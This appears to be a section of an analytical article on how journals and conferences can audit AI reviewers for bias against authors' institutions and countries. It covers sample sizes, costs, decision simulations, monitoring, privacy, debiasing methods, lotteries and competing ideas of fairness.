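The journal should set a limit on the bias it will tolerate before it sees any results. Otherwise it may choose a limit that the system happens to meet. A limit of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale seems reasonable if AI writes one of four reviews. At a conference that accepts 30% of papers, with the same spread of scores as in the earlier example, a penalty of that size would lower the chance of acceptance by 0.7 percentage points. If the AI score alone decided acceptance, the chance would fall by 2.8 percentage points, and the limit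 should be stricter.

### How many papers the audit needs

To detect an average shift of $\delta$ between two versions of the same papers, the journal needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.8^2}{0.1^2} \approx 502$$

papers. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of 0.1 points.

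A standard deviation of 0.8 for the paired differences is realistic for a fairly consistent model. In a study of writing style, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review the same ten papers ten times each. Scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.48 points with GPT-5.5 and 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Subtracting one review's score from another's multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2}$, so the paired differences would have standard deviations of about 0.7 and 1.75 even if the author had no effect on the scores.

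Averaging several runs of each version reduces the noise. The table compares a model whose scores vary by 0.5 points between runs with one whose scores vary by 1.24. For both models, the true effect of the institution is assumed to vary from paper to paper, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

| Runs per version | Consistent model: papers / total reviews | Noisy model: papers / total reviews |
|---|---|---|
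| 1 | 502 / 1,004 | 2,524 / 5,048 |
| 2 | 306 / 1,224 | 1,317 / 5,268 |
| 5 | 188 / 1,880 | 593 / 5,930 |

Running the system more times on each paper reduces the number of papers needed but increases the total number of reviews. The test would still need at least about 110 papers, however many runs it used, because the institution's effect differs between papers. A journal that tests both rank and country has two chances of a false alarm. Halving the 5% significance level for each test accounts for this, but raises the number of papers needed from 502 to about 608.

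The system should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within the limit. A result that is not statistically significant is not enough, because even a badly biased system could produce one if tested on too few papers. With 502 papers, an unbiased system would pass the confidence interval test about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 672 papers.

Leysen and colleagues paid about $1,380 for 23,652 reviews, or 5.8 cents each. At that price, an audit that reviewed four versions of each of 502 papers twice would cost about $230. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most expensive model they used, it would cost nearly $1,200. Their models did little reasoning before answering, so a more elaborate review system would cost more.

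### From scores to decisions

An average penalty poorly predicts how many decisions will change. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top 27.4% are accepted. They took one accepted paper at a time, gave it a statement that an AI agent had run the experiments, and checked whether its new rating was still high enough for acceptance. Some papers would be rejected on a second review anyway, so the researchers subtracted the share that were rejected when reviewed again with no change to the statement.

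| AI reviewer | Average loss in rating | Additional accepted papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.19 points | 18 percentage points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.48 points | 16 percentage points |
| Jev, most likely rating | 0.11 points | 13 percentage points |
| Jev, average rating | 0.44 points | 77 percentage points |

The margins of error are wide, but Argon's penalty was more than twice Sonnet's, and about the same number of papers lost their place under each. Jev is a model that gives a probability for each possible rating, and both of its rows come from the same reviews. Its most likely rating usually stayed the same when the statement changed, but its average rating, weighted by those probabilities, fell for 144 of the 150 papers. Many accepted papers were only just above the threshold. A journal should therefore run this simulation with its own acceptance rate and set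 a second limit for changed decisions.

The simulation changes one paper at a time, so it would overstate the loss if many submissions received the same penalty and the acceptance threshold dropped.

### When the system changes

An audit result applies only to the system that the journal tested, and changing the review form can matter as much as changing the model. When Leysen and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash only for a rating, it took 4.12 points off papers supposedly written by AI, compared with 0.51 points when they asked it to write a review first.

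| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model or its version | The whole audit |
| The instructions, the review form or the way the journal reads the score | The whole audit |
| Web search or file conversion | Whether author names reach the model, then a smaller audit |
| The acceptance rate or the weight of the AI review | Only the simulated decisions, using the stored reviews |

The journal should use a dated version of the model, if the company offers one, so that the model does not change during a review round. It should also add new papers to the test set each year, because a later model may have been trained on the published versions of the old ones, with the real authors' names.

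### Monitoring during use

To measure how editors and reviewers respond to AI reviews, which an audit cannot do, a conference can give the reviews to a random half of its papers and compare the effect on papers from little-known and famous institutions. Kim and colleagues showed at ICML that a large conference can randomize AI rules without disrupting its decisions.

Scores suit this comparison better than acceptance rates, which are too noisy at most venues. If paper scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a conference needs about 4,500 papers to detect whether AI reviews widen the gap between the two groups' scores by 0.2 points. If reviewers entered one score before seeing the AI review and another afterwards, and the change between them had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 800 papers would be enough. Comparing scores would still miss any direct influence of the AI review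 on the area chair.

A small journal could do something similar without random assignment. The editor would record a provisional decision, read the AI review and then record a final decision. After a few years, the journal could check whether AI reviews had turned decisions against papers from little-known institutions more often than against papers from prestigious ones. Some editors might stick to their first decision because they had written it down, which would make the AI's influence look smaller than it is.

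Venues can also compare acceptance rates for papers with equal human scores, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, though a gap alone does not prove bias. They took precautions worth copying, such as publishing their analysis plan in advance, correcting for the number of tests and reporting how often they could identify an author's institution in each year. If the missing affiliations mostly belong to independent researchers, leaving those papers out could hide the bias the venue is looking for.

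### Small groups and privacy

If a journal reports that it rejected all six papers it received from Ethiopia in a year, colleagues who know which researchers submitted will learn that those researchers were rejected. Ibrahim and colleagues left out any group with fewer than ten papers. Readers may still be able to work out a missing group's results if the journal publishes a total from which they can subtract the other groups.

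Bias is also hard to measure in small groups. With 20 papers and an acceptance rate of 25%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Combining several years or neighbouring countries helps with both problems. But a journal that grouped countries as broadly as AlDahoul and colleagues, who put Qatar and Singapore in the Global South, could miss a penalty that affects only the poorer countries. Grouping countries by national income would probably work better.

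The journal should tell authors how it will use their affiliations. A staff member who takes no part in decisions can replace each affiliation with a rank band and an income group before the analysis. This also prevents the monitoring from revealing names to editors who would not otherwise see them.

### Changing the AI

If the audit finds a bias, the simplest response is to tell the model to ignore the author's institution, but evidence from hiring suggests that this is unreliable. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions on models that screened job candidates. The instructions worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added a real company's description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The models favoured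 Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and their written reasoning did not reveal this bias.

Review instructions often contain the same kind of pressure to be selective. In their affiliation audit, Macharla Vasu and colleagues asked models to be "extremely selective and critical". A fairness instruction that works on a short test might therefore fail in a full review system, so the journal should repeat the whole audit after adding the instruction.

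Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal calculations. They compared a model's internal activity for two groups of people, found the direction in which it differed, and set the activity for every candidate to the midpoint along that direction. The remaining gaps were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not normally give to customers. The researchers tested it for race and gender, and it is not known whether it would also work for bias based on a person's university.

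Telling a model to ignore something can remove a bias but also make the model less discerning. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied models that chose the better of two answers and gave too much weight to citations. Strict instructions to ignore citations removed this bias, but the models then called some pairs a tie even though human judges had confirmed that one answer was better. Removing the citation formatting first, then comparing the answers in a second step, recovered nearly all of these distinctions. By analogy, removing an author's name should work better than asking a reviewer to ignore it.

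The journal could also combine ratings from several models. When Leysen and colleagues asked six models for only a rating, the statement about an AI agent lowered the average rating from every model, by 0.09 to 0.48 points (using Jev's most likely rating). Averaging the six would leave a penalty of 0.19 points. This is smaller than the worst model's penalty, but the journal would do better to choose the model with the smallest bias, provided that model can also tell good papers from bad.

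Adding an AI editor to check the AI reviewers may achieve little. In Alharbi's experiment, an AI editor read two AI reviews and the full paper before each decision. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a simple rule that accepted every paper with an average AI score of at least 6.

Withholding the AI's score stops an editor from adding it to the other scores, but much of the bias may remain in the text of the review. In the study of writing style, confident wording also led to more praise in the reviews. The share of positive comments correlated with the overall rating at 0.81, so an editor could often guess the withheld score. The system should still produce a score that only the auditors see, since bias is much harder to measure from text alone.

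### Changing the editorial process

A right of reply lets authors correct factual errors, such as a claim that they left out an experiment that is in the appendix, but it cannot help with a score that is 0.2 points too low for no stated reason. Appeals may even favour researchers at famous institutions, who have more experience of arguing with editors. If 30% of rejected authors at top institutions appealed and 10% of the others did, and one appeal in five succeeded, appeals would overturn 6% of the first group's rejections and 2% of the second's.

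Journals can reduce this problem by having an editor who has not seen the AI review reread a random sample of rejected papers, whether or not the authors appeal. If the editor reversed decisions more often for papers from little-known institutions, that would be a warning that something was wrong. Authors who appeal should be able to ask for the same kind of fresh reading.

Recruiting a wider range of reviewers and editors could help reduce reviewers' preference for authors like themselves, which Howell and colleagues distinguish from a preference for high-status authors. They cite research by James Zumel Dumlao and Misha Teplitskiy on how a lack of diversity among reviewers benefits scientists from wealthier countries. Recruiting in other countries should reduce that advantage. It would do less to reduce prestige bias if reviewers at small universities admire Harvard as much as other reviewers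 do. The WSDM experiment found no clear preference for authors from the reviewer's own country, so the benefit may also vary between fields.

New reviewers could still improve decisions in other ways. Someone who works in Kenya is more likely to notice that an AI review has asked for data that no Kenyan agency collects. Editors matter more than reviewers here because they make the decision. Unpaid reviewing takes time from research, so a journal that recruits in under-resourced regions should offer something in return, such as training or a waiver of its publication fees.

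Publishing the system's instructions and audit results lets outsiders check the journal's claims, but it also makes the system easier to manipulate. Macharla Vasu and colleagues warn that authors could use findings like theirs to write papers that please AI reviewers, and large laboratories have more staff to do this. A conference could publish the audit results before submissions open and the exact instructions after it has made its decisions. Authors then couldn't tailor their papers to the published instructions in that round, though they could use them to prepare for the next.

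### Drawing lots for borderline papers

A lottery removes favouritism from the final choice, since a random draw takes no account of the author. About a dozen research funders had tried one by early 2025. They all had experts remove the weaker proposals first, but their methods differed:

- The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties at the funding line.
- The Volkswagen Foundation funds outstanding proposals directly and draws lots among the other good ones.
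- The Health Research Council of New Zealand puts every proposal that experts consider fundable into the draw.

In surveys in New Zealand and Germany, researchers had mixed opinions of lotteries but preferred partial lotteries to a draw among all applicants. Critics point out that there is little evidence so far that lotteries reduce bias or costs.

At a conference, the direct gain from choosing among borderline papers by lottery would probably be small. Suppose 1,000 borderline papers compete for 500 places, and half of them come from little-known institutions. If that half's acceptance rate were 2.8 percentage points lower than the other half's, the gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found at ICLR 2026, area chairs would accept 243 papers from little-known institutions, compared with about 250 under a lottery.

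The draw also cannot correct a bias in the scores that decide which papers enter it. The range of scores that counts as "borderline" has to be narrow. Among the papers that Ibrahim and colleagues studied, the score still strongly affected the chance of acceptance, so a draw among all of them would discard a lot of useful information. The Swiss method suits conferences best because it uses a draw only when reviewers cannot separate the papers.

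### Three ideas of fairness

People disagree about what a fair system would do, although all these tests and remedies rely on agreement about it. Some want identical papers to receive identical treatment. Others want reviewers to allow for unequal resources. A third group would accept any system less biased than the human reviewers it assists or replaces.

In a hypothetical example, a team at the University of Lagos submits a paper on a new method for recognizing spoken Yoruba. The team tested the method on only one dataset because it could not afford more computing time. The conference accepts papers that score at least 6.0 and can choose between three AI review systems. The table shows the score each system would give the paper, and the score it would give the same paper if it came from TU Munich.

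| Reviewer | From Lagos | From Munich |
|---|---|---|
| AI that never sees the institution | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| AI that adds 0.3 points for teams in poorer countries | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| AI that takes 0.1 points off little-known institutions | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Human reviewers who see the names | 5.4 | 5.8 |

People who want identical treatment would choose the first system, which would reject the Lagos team's paper. Those who want an allowance for resources would choose the second, the only one that accepts the paper. The third group would be content with any of the AI systems, including the one that still penalizes Lagos, because the human reviewers are worse.

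The case for treating all institutions identically is that readers use the results, and a single dataset is equally weak evidence wherever the authors work. Leysen and colleagues argue similarly about AI use, saying that a reviewer should judge the data, code and analysis, whoever or whatever produced them.

The objection to identical treatment is that it favours well-funded teams. The Munich team could perhaps have run the missing tests in a week, while the Lagos team may have done excellent work with what it had. But a bonus based on country is a crude correction, because it would also go to a well-funded laboratory in Lagos and miss a poorly funded researcher in Munich. It might also lead readers to assume that papers from Nigeria had met a lower standard. And a model might apply such a bonus without anyone choosing it, much as large models favoured requests from poorer countries in the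 experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues.

The third view has practical appeal because human review is so unreliable. In defence of using AI for some tasks, Leysen and colleagues note that the two committees in the NeurIPS experiment each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But to show that an AI system is less biased than its human reviewers, a journal would need the kind of experiment that Howell and colleagues call for, in which people and models assess the same papers. Without that comparison, the claim that the system is "better than humans" is only a guess. Being better than humans is also a very low standard at a journal whose reviewers are strongly biased.

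These views conflict less if the conference keeps the allowance for resources out of the score. It could judge both papers by the same standard, then offer the Lagos team free computing time and a later deadline for the missing tests. This would cost money and delay publication, but it would give readers stronger evidence and the team a real chance. The audit could then test for identical treatment. At a minimum, the system would have to be less biased than human reviewers before the conference used it.

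### Who should run the audit

An organization that uses an AI reviewer should pay for the audit, since it gains from the time saved. It should not leave the testing to the company that sells the system, which has an interest in a good result. Large publishers and conferences can afford to have outside researchers choose the papers, run the tests and publish the findings. An audit need not be expensive. Howell and colleagues list no funding for their audit of more than 400,000 responses.

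A small journal's audit is limited more by its number of papers than by money. With 60 borderline papers and five runs of each version, a journal using a consistent model could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.18 points or more. Ten such journals would have 600 papers between them, and a scholarly society or research funder could run one audit for all ten if they used the same model and instructions. The journals should come from related fields, because Howell and colleagues measured a prestige penalty more than three times as large in the social sciences as in the physical sciences.

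The shared auditor would need access to unpublished manuscripts, so authors would have to agree to this access when they submit. Companies that sell AI reviewers could help pay for the audits through a common fund, as long as they had no say in which papers were chosen or whether the results were published. A journal that can neither run an audit nor join one should limit AI to tasks such as checking references, where an author's institution is less likely to influence the result.
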